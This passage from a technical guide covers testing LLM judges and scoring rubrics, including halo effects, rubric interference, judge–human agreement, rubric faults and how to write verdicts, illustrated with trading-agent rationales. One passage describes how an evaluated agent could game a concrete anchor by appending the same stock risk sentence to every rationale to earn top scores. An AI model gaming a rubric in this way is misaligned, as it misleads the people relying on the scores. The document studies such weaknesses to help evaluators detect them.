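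GPT-4 detected more of the targeted damage than the other model did, but damage to unrelated qualities also affected its scores more. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Both models are long out of date, so the figures don't describe current judges, but the table is a good template for testing them.

A tester can also keep the text fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, using a small model to reverse the meaning of each criterion. The judge's verdict flipped for only 16.8% of the pairs when Gemma wrote the answers and 32.2% when Llama did. The paper counts every unflipped verdict as a failure, which is too strict because the correct verdict is sometimes the same for both criteria. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing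 a doctor meets neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor".

### Why correlated scores don't prove halo

High correlations between a judge's scores for different dimensions don't by themselves show a halo effect, because the qualities being scored may occur together. If careful writers check the limits, cite the right data and discuss the risks, while careless writers do none of these, even an accurate judge will give highly correlated scores.

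Human scores on different criteria also correlate. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former management consultants score 210 AI-written reports on five criteria, which another expert had reviewed to reduce overlap. Correlations between the criteria still ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, averaging 0.60. The highest was between accurate data and correct calculations. Those two may really overlap, since an agent that never opened the source files would get both wrong. But only one expert scored each report, so the study can't distinguish real overlap from a halo effect.

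Ordinary texts also provide few cases where qualities conflict. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, as well as overall. In only 10.2% of pairs, people preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. A judge that scored general quality could do well on most of the remaining pairs. Edits that damage one quality at a time create such conflicts.

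Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found even higher correlations. They asked GPT-5 Thinking to score another model's written reasoning from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity and justification of the answer, and then for overall quality. All the correlations were at least 0.9, so they used only the overall score. This was sensible whatever caused the correlations, because the separate scores added little information about these texts.

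The prompt may have contributed to the correlations between the scores. It requested all five scores in one reply and included the correct answer, with an instruction to ignore whether the model had answered correctly. If correctness influenced the judge anyway, it would have raised or lowered all five scores. That influence would also weaken another of the paper's arguments, that the link between reasoning scores and correct answers supports the scores.

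### Estimating halo from what is left over

To estimate halo, Sunkavalli first removed the effect of each essay's overall quality. A statistical model predicted every score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity, the difficulty of the competency (the exam's name for a dimension) and the scoring round. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument on two essays. If a judge gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both, the residuals for grammar and argument are both 40 on the first essay and both −40 on the second. This correlation suggests that a general impression affected both scores.

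Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals for different competencies. Across the 12 judges scoring Brazilian essays, it averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations, averaged over repeated calls, were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, so much of that correlation probably reflects real differences in quality. Residuals for two closely related competencies could also correlate without any halo, because the model gives each essay only one level of quality.

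Whether judges show more halo than people is unclear. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the judges' average residual halo was above the pooled human figure by slightly more than the 0.10 the plan required. But the judges scored the Brazilian essays, while the trained human raters scored two sets of English essays, with almost no residual halo on one set and 0.26 on the other.

Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the direction reversed:

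| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the human raters' halo figures had also risen sharply, even though their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because the first analysis of the English essays included only human scores, so the raters' general impressions helped determine each essay's estimated quality. In the second analysis, the 11 judges had far more influence on that estimate, and the human raters' differing impressions ended up in their residuals.

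Sunkavalli therefore considers the question unresolved, and says that residual halo can't be compared across studies that use different essays or different models. The second comparison is better because everyone scored the same texts, but it was added after the result of the first was known.

### Whether the overall verdict follows from the dimensions

If a judge gives both separate scores and an overall verdict, a tester can check how closely they are related. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a test in which LLM judges compare answers to 500 difficult questions. Their judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. A regression predicted the verdict from the five scores:

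overall = b₀ + b₁(correctness) + b₂(completeness) + b₃(safety) + b₄(conciseness) + b₅(style) + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The better of the two left these shares of the variation unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
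| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric, but some of it may have other causes. The prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, whereas the regression gave each criterion the same weight for every question. A judge that put correctness first for mathematics and style first for poetry would follow its instructions and still look inconsistent. Missing scores also counted as "no preference", and about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores were missing in the main comparisons. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a figure near 90%.

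The criteria also seemed to measure the same thing. In one set of comparisons, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The paper doesn't specify whether these correlations are between individual judgements or between models' average scores. If they are between averages, they are weak evidence of halo, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to one with only 125 million parameters, and a much stronger model will usually be better on most criteria. Averaging would also explain how five nearly interchangeable scores could predict individual verdicts so badly. The rubric encouraged some overlap, since it included a note that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

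Feuer and colleagues combine discriminant validity with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent each criterion's scores are across questions. Zhu objects that a high alpha of this kind, like a high KR-20, may only mean that the scored texts vary a lot, for example because one model is very weak.

### Scoring dimensions together or separately

When a judge gives every score in one reply, its assessment of one dimension could affect its scores on the others. In an exploratory test with six cheaper judges and 125 essays, Sunkavalli used a separate call for each of the five competencies. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges.

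Scoring each dimension in a separate call can lower halo without improving the scores. Each call has its own random variation, which lowers the correlation between dimensions even if the judge distinguishes them no better than before. Averaging several calls for each dimension would reduce this effect, and if halo stayed low, random variation would be a less likely explanation.

A verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in separate and joint scoring for 88.7% of criteria, but all verdicts matched in only 36% of samples. The 36% is low mainly because every verdict in a sample has to match. If each verdict changed independently 11.3% of the time, about 30% of samples with ten criteria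 would match fully. Still, repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain most of the changes.

The effect was larger on a test with three dimensions scored from 1 to 5, which is closer to a typical rubric. Separate and joint scores matched only 70.1% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 72.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Training the larger model to reproduce its separate scores when scoring jointly raised the match to 83.6%. Because this training uses the separate scores as the standard, the improvement shows that the model became more consistent but doesn't show that it became more accurate.

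To test a rubric for interference, a tester can score the same texts with one dimension alone, with the full set, with the dimensions reordered, and with a few irrelevant criteria added. That dimension's score should stay the same each time.

Other studies disagree about whether separate scoring is more accurate. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), four models judged answers to prompts with images. Joint scoring generally made them less sensitive to cases where one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another, though the size of the effect varied by model. Mikhailov and colleagues found the opposite for text when they asked 12 judges to explain each verdict. Separate calls then lowered every judge's agreement with human preferences, but made little difference on average when no explanations were requested.

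Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive LLM judges score criteria both jointly and separately on seven public test collections. Their main conclusions about how the judges compared with cheaper classifiers were the same either way. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of models largely intact. They conclude that joint scoring didn't cause the problems they found. The stable ranking is weak support for this, because the same model could come first both times even if the judge couldn't tell correctness from style.

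Separate scoring is a reasonable default, given the evidence on halo and interference, but a tester can check it for a particular rubric by filling in the edit-by-dimension table once with joint calls and once with separate calls. With 100 base items, each with an original and three edited versions, this takes 400 joint calls and 1,200 separate ones per judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate calls raised the cost by much less, proportionally, than they raised the number of calls. The better method has larger falls on the diagonal and smaller illegitimate falls elsewhere. The tester should then score the real rationales with the same method, because a table from separate calls is weak evidence about scores from joint ones.

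## What to do with a dimension that fails the agreement check

Low agreement limits how much we can learn from a single score. Suppose two judges are equally good, make independent errors, and give constraint awareness scores that correlate at 0.2. Only a fifth of the variation in either judge's scores comes from something they both respond to. Each judge's scores therefore correlate with that shared quality at √0.2, or about 0.45.

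A dimension that fails its agreement gate can still separate correct control rationales from wrong ones when scores are averaged over many texts. If the scores have a variance of 1, 0.8 of it is error. The substance effect for one base item uses four scores, and its error variance is (4 × 0.8)/4, or 0.8. With 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8/100), or about 0.09 points, so a true effect of half a point would be more than five standard errors from zero.

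With real judges, one may measure the quality well while the others don't, and the agreement figure doesn't show which one.

### Random noise and different readings

Each judge's own results show whether the judges are noisy or read the dimension differently. Here are invented figures for two panels, where repeatability is the correlation between a judge's scores on two runs:

| Judge | Repeatability | Substance effect | Style effect |
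|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy panel, judge A | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Noisy panel, judge B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Split panel, judge A | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Split panel, judge B | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Both panels have an average substance effect of 0.75. In the noisy panel, both judges respond to the same thing, but their scores change from run to run. Averaging five calls would raise each judge's repeatability to about 0.68 and bring their scores closer together. In the split panel, judge A consistently responds to the figures and judge B to polish. More calls wouldn't help, and averaging the two judges would mix the two qualities in one score.

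This comparison needs repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by LLMs, uses three runs because one run can't separate a judge's consistent scoring of a text from random variation. In the trading experiment, two of the three judges scored each text only once, so the data can't fully show whether the kappa of 0.20 for constraint awareness came from noise or from different readings.

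Noise can be substantial. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Random variation accounted for about 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's.

A judge should also give similar scores when the wording of its prompt changes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests this first and compares the judge with people only if the judge passes. It interprets reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability depends partly on how much the scored texts vary.

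### Finding the cause

It makes sense to begin with causes that existing scores can reveal, then run new judge calls, and recruit people last.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of scores | Count how often each judge gives each score | Nearly all scores are the same or one point apart |
| Different severity | Compare kappa with the rank correlation | The rank correlation is much higher |
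| Vague anchor | Ask each judge which evidence decided its score | Judges apply the same anchor to different evidence |
| Several qualities in one dimension | Ask for a separate verdict on each quality | Judges agree on the parts but combine them differently |
| Missing information | Add the information to the prompt | Agreement rises |
| Disagreement among competent people | Have qualified people score the texts independently, with the same anchors and information | They disagree too, even after discussing the anchors |

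Several causes can occur together. A many-facet Rasch model helps by estimating severity separately from the quality of the texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to scores for summaries:

log[P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the dimension and τ is the threshold between scores c and c + 1. If one judge is 1 unit more severe than another, its odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores are about 2.7 times lower on every text. The study also checks that judges use all five scores, because a threshold that judges rarely cross is hard to estimate.

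If severity explains the disagreement, this model should fit well. Large errors on particular texts suggest that judges read those texts or the anchors differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, and warns against adjusting the model until it fits.

Calibration can correct a judge's severity without changing the rubric. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the worst-affected judge wrongly failed 56% of essays before calibration and 10% after.

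Rewording a dimension may not be enough if competent people disagree about it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that LLM judges agreed with people significantly more where the people agreed with one another. An editor can force agreement by choosing one reading of a disputed quality, but that choice belongs to whoever will use the scores.

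### Faults in the rubric

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, a guide from April 2026, classify the ways a rubric can fail. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics, revising their list of faults over four rounds until they found no new ones. The examples in this table are invented:

| Group | Fault | Example in a trading rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | "Handles risk thoughtfully" |
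| Reliability | Non-atomic | One mark for both stating the limits and citing recent prices |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Asks whether the holding is within the limit but gives no account details |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Requires the calculation to be in a table |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | Covers cash but never leverage |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Gives a 5 for naming every limit |
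| Consequential validity | Low signal | Requires only the name of the asset |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Rewards the same leverage check under two criteria |

An agreement check is best at finding reliability faults. It can miss other faults, since judges could agree perfectly on a rubric that never mentions leverage or one that rewards a list of limits. A low-signal criterion can lower kappa, but only by narrowing the range of scores.

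The experts agreed with one another on the faults with an average kappa of 0.64. They found 87% of the LLM-written rubrics subjective, compared with 53% of the human-written ones. They found 63% of the human-written rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the LLM-written ones.

Automatic detection is much less useful for some faults than others. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for detecting subjective wording and zero for detecting hackable rubrics. But the prevalence figures suggest that about seven in ten test rubrics had subjective wording, and if so, flagging every rubric would score above 0.8 for that fault.

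The wording of a criterion may also influence verdicts independently of the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, classifiers that saw only the criteria predicted a small judge's pass or fail verdicts better than chance, for both medical conversations and research questions.

Even a perfect judge could produce the predictability that the paper treats as a warning sign. Most answers will pass "is polite" and few will pass "gives the exact starting dose", so some verdicts are easy to guess from the wording alone. Control texts remove this explanation if half of the texts for each criterion deserve a pass. The wording then doesn't help predict a perfect judge's verdicts, so if a classifier can still predict the real judge's verdicts from the wording, the judge is biased.

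### Remedies and their costs

Splitting a dimension helps when judges agree on its parts but weigh them differently. This adds work because each new dimension needs its own anchors, control texts and agreement check, and someone has to decide how to combine the scores.

Extra guidance can help one judge and hurt another. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score five qualities of student essays. When each quality was scored in a separate call, adding context and three example essays for one essay question improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five qualities but significantly lowered Llama's on three.

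Another remedy is to make the judge quote evidence before it scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence that a program checks against the text. Marks of 2, 1, 1 and 0 earn 4 of 8 possible points, which corresponds to a 3 on a five-point scale. Finally, RULERS uses 200 human-scored examples to match the scores to the human scale.

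On argumentative essays, GPT-4o-mini's weighted kappa with human scores was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.46 with direct scoring. Applying the same calibration to the direct scores raised their kappa to only 0.54, so calibration doesn't explain the whole improvement. The evidence step may not explain much of it either, because removing that step lowered kappa by only 0.02 to 0.05 across four data sets, which is hard to distinguish from chance given the standard errors.

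Quotations are still useful for auditing because readers can see what the judge relied on. But finding the quoted words in the text doesn't show that they justify the score. For example, the wrong rationales about Company A contain plenty of arithmetic that a judge could quote. The method also uses more tokens than a single direct score. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric can produce a vague checklist.

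Code is better for arithmetic, such as checking a trade against a limit, but it needs structured data or a model that extracts the figures correctly. It also measures something slightly different, because a trade can stay within a limit that the rationale's writer never checked. A firm that cares about both could use code to test compliance and an LLM judge to assess whether the rationale shows the check.

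Dropping the dimension avoids this work but leaves a gap in what the rubric covers. If the overall score averages six equally weighted dimensions, dropping one raises each remaining dimension's weight from 1/6 to 1/5, which could change the ranking of agents.

### Making a vague anchor checkable

Chang and colleagues required written arithmetic for a high constraint awareness score, but many qualities have no calculation to ask for. Suppose the top anchor for uncertainty handling is "discusses uncertainty thoughtfully". One judge might reward any hedge, while another might expect a plan for losses. An invented replacement could be:

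| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Names a specific event that could make this trade lose money, gives evidence for how likely it is, and explains how the risk affects the position's size or exit |
| 3 | Names a specific event but doesn't connect it to the decision |
| 1 | Gives no risk, or only a general one such as "markets are volatile" |

Judges can now point to a sentence that meets each requirement. A full scale would also define scores of 2 and 4 and penalize hedging on facts the agent could look up.

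The new wording may have narrowed the construct. Suppose a rationale reads, "My forecast has been wrong in four of the last ten hours, so I am buying half the usual amount." The agent handles uncertainty sensibly but names no event, so its rationale can't earn even a 3. Another agent could add "a 3% fall is possible, as happened last week, so I will sell if it happens" to every rationale and earn a 5 even when the main risk to the trade is something else.

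Before adopting the anchor, the tester should write control texts of both kinds and ask people who understand the intended quality to score them without seeing the new anchors. If they think the first kind deserves a high score, the anchor could accept either a specific event or a measured weakness in the forecast. If the firm wants only named events and planned responses, a narrower name such as "risk planning" would be more accurate. The second kind tests whether the anchor is easy to exploit, which Roy and colleagues found is a common problem with concrete criteria.

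### When clearer wording doesn't bring judges closer to people

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether disagreement among judges can guide the repair of a rubric without human scores. The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The texts were news summaries, answers from medical conversations, and replies from general conversations, all of which already had human ratings.

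An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided the rubrics into 75 sub-criteria, using the existing categories for the medical answers. The judges gave a verdict on each sub-criterion for a development set, and Han and Kim calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed. For example, if three judges pass a text and two fail it, 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. The editor then rewrote the 23 most contested clauses after seeing the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. As a control, it made the same kind of edits to 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest.

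The table shows the change from the original rubric, and how the revised rubric compared with the control. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Texts | Agreement among judges, change from original | Agreement among judges, difference from control | Agreement with people, change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
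| Medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversation replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement with people is measured differently for each set of texts, so those figures can't be compared across sets. Han and Kim had decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the change on the summaries met this standard. The fall in agreement with doctors on the medical answers wasn't significant after correction for nine tests.

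On the summaries, average alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. With a threshold of 0.6, the original rubric would have failed the agreement check and the revised one would have passed, although the judges had come no closer to the experts. Han and Kim didn't test for equivalence, so they don't claim that agreement with experts stayed the same, but the interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.02 unlikely.

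Han and Kim explain that disagreement between judges shows where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters had in mind. If judges disagree about whether "considers constraints" requires figures, an editor can make them more consistent by choosing either answer, and could choose the one the firm's risk officer would reject. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human scores, or the original instructions to raters, to decide what the clause should mean.

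Rewriting the contested clauses may even lead to less agreement with people than rewriting other clauses. The control rubric, in which other clauses were rewritten, agreed with people slightly better on all three sets of texts, but every interval for the difference included zero. On the summaries, the difference was 0.022, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.043.

The study has other limits. Only 15% of the medical items used an edited criterion, which would dilute any effect there. The editor belonged to the same model family as three of the judges, and each clause got only one rewrite. Not every judge became more stable after the edits. On the summaries, the share of run pairs in which Opus gave different scores rose from 8.6% to 11.3%, while Flash-Lite's share fell from 10.2% to 5.1%.

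Some of Han and Kim's side results are relevant to other remedies. Just presenting the summary rubric as a list of sub-criteria lowered alpha by 0.021. On the medical answers, grades from the official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, agreed with doctors less than grades from the original rubric did (0.619 compared with 0.681). The two prompts also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that explanations cause errors.

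They also planned to replace some sub-criteria with code, but the editor found none that matched its four simple checkers, which looked for faults such as repeated phrases and cut-off endings. They would have accepted a checker only if it agreed with the majority of judges at least 90% of the time. For arithmetic, that rule could reject a correct program because the judges were wrong, so known answers would be a better standard.

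One criterion shows why agreement isn't enough. It passes a medical answer only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. In a test before the main experiment, one answer consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed it. The double negative probably caused Haiku's error, and a positive instruction such as "fail any answer that asks a question" might have prevented it. The later search for contested clauses didn't select this criterion for editing. Han and Kim's test answer exposed the error because it clearly deserved to fail.

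### Revising a rubric from weak answers

Deliberately weak answers can also show how to revise a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. One model writes an answer that has a serious defect but should still earn full marks under the current rubric. A separate model checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. Another then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the weak answer loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria remain.

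In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, and RubricArmor's did so 77.1% of the time, 3.1 points above the best competing method. Describing possible defects without writing actual answers gave only 71.7%, and writing answers without planting and confirming a defect gave 72.8%. The average number of criteria on one test collection rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement didn't come from much longer rubrics. Yang and colleagues warn that mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

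*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also adds criteria to catch weak answers, but then removes misleading ones. It drops a criterion if a weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than a stronger model's, or if an evasive answer could satisfy it.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured success by how closely the rubrics' rankings of new answers matched those from expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.364 for the initial rubrics, 0.388 after adding criteria from weak answers, 0.408 after pruning, and 0.428 after a second round. These correlations are still modest, and they recommend that experts always review the results.

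Both systems write a separate rubric for each question, but a dimension such as constraint awareness has to work for many trades. A criterion about one misstated holding would be useless for other trades, so the revision should describe the general fault, such as figures that don't match the account. Pruning criteria by comparing strong and weak models could also keep one that rewards the strong model's polish. Comparing correct and wrong control rationales written in the same style would avoid this.

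### Testing the revised dimension

A revised dimension must pass both the agreement check and the control tests again, on texts not used in the revision. The control tests are needed because agreement alone could reflect a new shared mistake. The texts must be new because the revised anchor could succeed on the old ones just by describing their particular errors.

Han and Kim kept 20% of their source texts for development, and no source appeared in both sets. Control rationales need the same separation by base item. If the final test needs 100 base items, a tester might write 130 and use 30 to revise the anchors. The new anchors also make earlier scores out of date, so the judges have to rescore any ordinary rationales the tester wants to compare.

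If the dimension fails again and the tester studies those failures to improve the wording, the test items become development items, and the next version needs new test items. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A dimension that should fail but has a 30% chance of passing each attempt by luck has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if every attempt uses new texts.

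## Deciding what the scores allow one to claim

Even after these tests, the claims a dimension's scores can support depend partly on the standard the tester compared the judge with, usually a set of human scores.

### When to rely on human raters

Chen and colleagues had people, not a model, decide whether an edit changed the correct verdict, so that blind spots shared by models would not go unnoticed. Chang and colleagues give people less authority. They treat a panel of investment experts as another fallible measuring instrument, and would put it through the same agreement checks and control texts as a panel of LLM judges.

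Each position suits a different question. Chen and colleagues' annotators could see the evidence and both versions of a sentence, so the answer didn't depend on future events. People can settle similar questions about a trading rationale, such as whether it compares leverage with the cap or whether a hedge fits the evidence. But they can't yet know whether the trade will turn out well, so their opinion of the trade shouldn't count as the correct answer. The two positions also differ less than they seem to, since Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators and dropped the types of edit with low agreement.

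The choice of human raters matters too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement among experts who scored summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" on relevance therefore means little unless it specifies which humans.

Experts can also disagree for good reasons. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which a senior expert settles each disputed label, and the team uses the pattern of disputes to fix unclear instructions. If the experts disagree more deeply, a larger group decides. A judge that sides with the minority on these items hasn't clearly made a mistake, so it makes sense to report them separately.

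### How close judges come to people

A judge can't be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with one another. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared the two kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored every answer. These are the average correlations between pairs of scorers:

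| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Task quality covers constraints that a scorer can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two qualities as subjective, and on those the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but much less with people. The judges must have shared some view of the answers that people didn't.

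A standard correction for noise estimates how closely the judges' shared view matches the people's:

correlation of shared views = r(judge, person) / √[r(judge, judge) × r(person, person)]

This gives 0.83 for task quality, 0.58 for linguistic acceptability and 0.67 for hallucinations. Adding judges brings their average rating closer to the rating they tend to share, so it helps only as far as that shared rating matches people's ratings.

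Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging two judges was enough to match a typical person on task quality. They project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short on the other two qualities. For hallucinations, the projected shortfall is tiny (a correlation of about 0.43 against 0.44), so that part of the conclusion is weak. The study also has only one verifiable quality, so it is hard to know whether verifiability explains the better result.

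A fair comparison measures judges and people against the same reference. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.418 to 0.519 if the reference is the average of all three people's scores, because averaging removes some of the noise in each person's scores. The correlation between two people is 0.474, so comparing it with 0.519 would make the judges look better than people. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by leaving one person out and comparing both that person's scores and the judge's with the average of the other two.

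An LLM judge can also agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still not give dependable scores, if the people don't agree reliably. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), LLM judges agreed with an expert slightly better than other people did, but no two groups agreed reliably. The instructions didn't specify how sceptical a rater should be before calling a question "substantially resolved".

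### When surface features predict the labels

Agreement with human labels is also weak evidence if surface features predict the labels. Chen and colleagues propose a measure of how much room a set of labels leaves for a judge to show that it responds to more than those features:

validation power = human ceiling − best surface-only predictor

The human ceiling is how well people can reproduce the labels. The surface-only score is how well a program can predict them from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Both are corrected for chance. If validation power is near zero, a program that ignores the construct can do as well as people, so even very high agreement with the labels is not evidence that the scorer measures the construct.

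The surface predictors matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes and 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels, or about 0.35 and 0.10 after correction for chance. Chen and colleagues didn't measure a human ceiling for either set. If people matched 80% of the labels in both, or 0.60 after correction, validation power would be about 0.25 for MT-Bench and 0.50 for RM-Bench.

On MT-Bench, a judge with 70% agreement would therefore barely beat a program that can't assess the answers. The three judges in Norman and colleagues' study that matched 84% to 85% of the votes did much better, although surface features may still have contributed to their agreement.

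RM-Bench does better because Liu and colleagues wrote every correct and every wrong answer in the same three styles, so the presence of headings, for example, doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. A judge that always prefers headings scores higher when only the correct answer has them and lower when only the wrong one does. The predictors' remaining advantage may come from differences within a style, such as the greater length of many wrong factual answers.

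Leaky labels may still be correct. People may have voted for longer answers in MT-Bench because those answers were more complete, or simply because they like long answers. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

Validation power depends on whether the judge sees one text or two. Chen and colleagues report that labels look much safer when the predictor sees one text at a time, but they compare chance-corrected figures for single texts with uncorrected percentages for pairs. On the corrected scale, leakage in MT-Bench is similar for single texts (0.30) and pairs (0.35), while leakage in RM-Bench is higher for single texts (0.22) than for pairs (0.10). Rubric scoring usually involves one text at a time, so a tester shouldn't rely on RM-Bench's lower figure for pairs.

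Control rationales avoid this problem if each text appears twice, once with a limit that makes it correct and once with a limit that makes it wrong. The surface predictor then scores zero after correction, and validation power equals the human ceiling.

### Writing the verdict

Chang and colleagues argue that a score without its test results is incomplete, and that each claim needs its own verdict. Two claims based on the same scores may deserve different verdicts. Their format has five fields:

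| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Scope | Overall ranking, ranking on one dimension, comparison of two agents, or result for a set of controls |
| Agreement | Publish, methodology or halt |
| Stability | Stable, tie or judge-dependent |
| Adversarial status | Passed, construct-sensitive, contaminated or not tested |
| Permitted claim | Headline, qualified or none |

The agreement entries use the kappa thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 described earlier. A claim is stable if it still holds when any one judge is removed. If it is not stable, an extra judge from another model family may show that the agents are effectively tied. Adversarial status records how the control rationales scored.

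A headline claim needs good results in every field. A halt, an unresolved dependence on one judge, or contamination that affects the claim is enough to rule out a headline claim. Claude's first place in the trading experiment passed on agreement and stability but was construct-sensitive because terse rationales scored low, so Chang and colleagues allowed a qualified claim. They did not allow the claim that Qwen ranked above Gemini, because the two were tied.

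The boundary between "construct-sensitive" and "contaminated" is unclear. Chang and colleagues called Claude's lead "construct-sensitive", the milder label, even though the terse controls scored 2.81 points below ordinary rationales. One workable rule is to call a claim contaminated if the measured style effect could produce the whole claimed difference.

Suppose agent A leads agent B by 0.5 points on two dimensions, and A writes in a more polished style. The tester uses Chang and colleagues' kappa thresholds and the earlier invented limits, which allow a style effect of at most 0.3 and require a substance effect of at least 1.0. Here are two invented verdicts:

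| Field | Uncertainty handling | Constraint awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A scores higher than B on this dimension | A scores higher than B on this dimension |
| Agreement | Publish: kappa 0.78 (0.72 to 0.84) | Methodology: kappa 0.31 (0.25 to 0.37) |
| Stability | Stable: A leads whichever judge is removed | Stable: A leads whichever judge is removed |
| Adversarial status | Contaminated: style effect 1.0 (0.84 to 1.16) | Passed: style effect 0.1 (−0.07 to 0.27), substance effect 1.3 (1.13 to 1.47) |
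| Permitted claim | None | Qualified |

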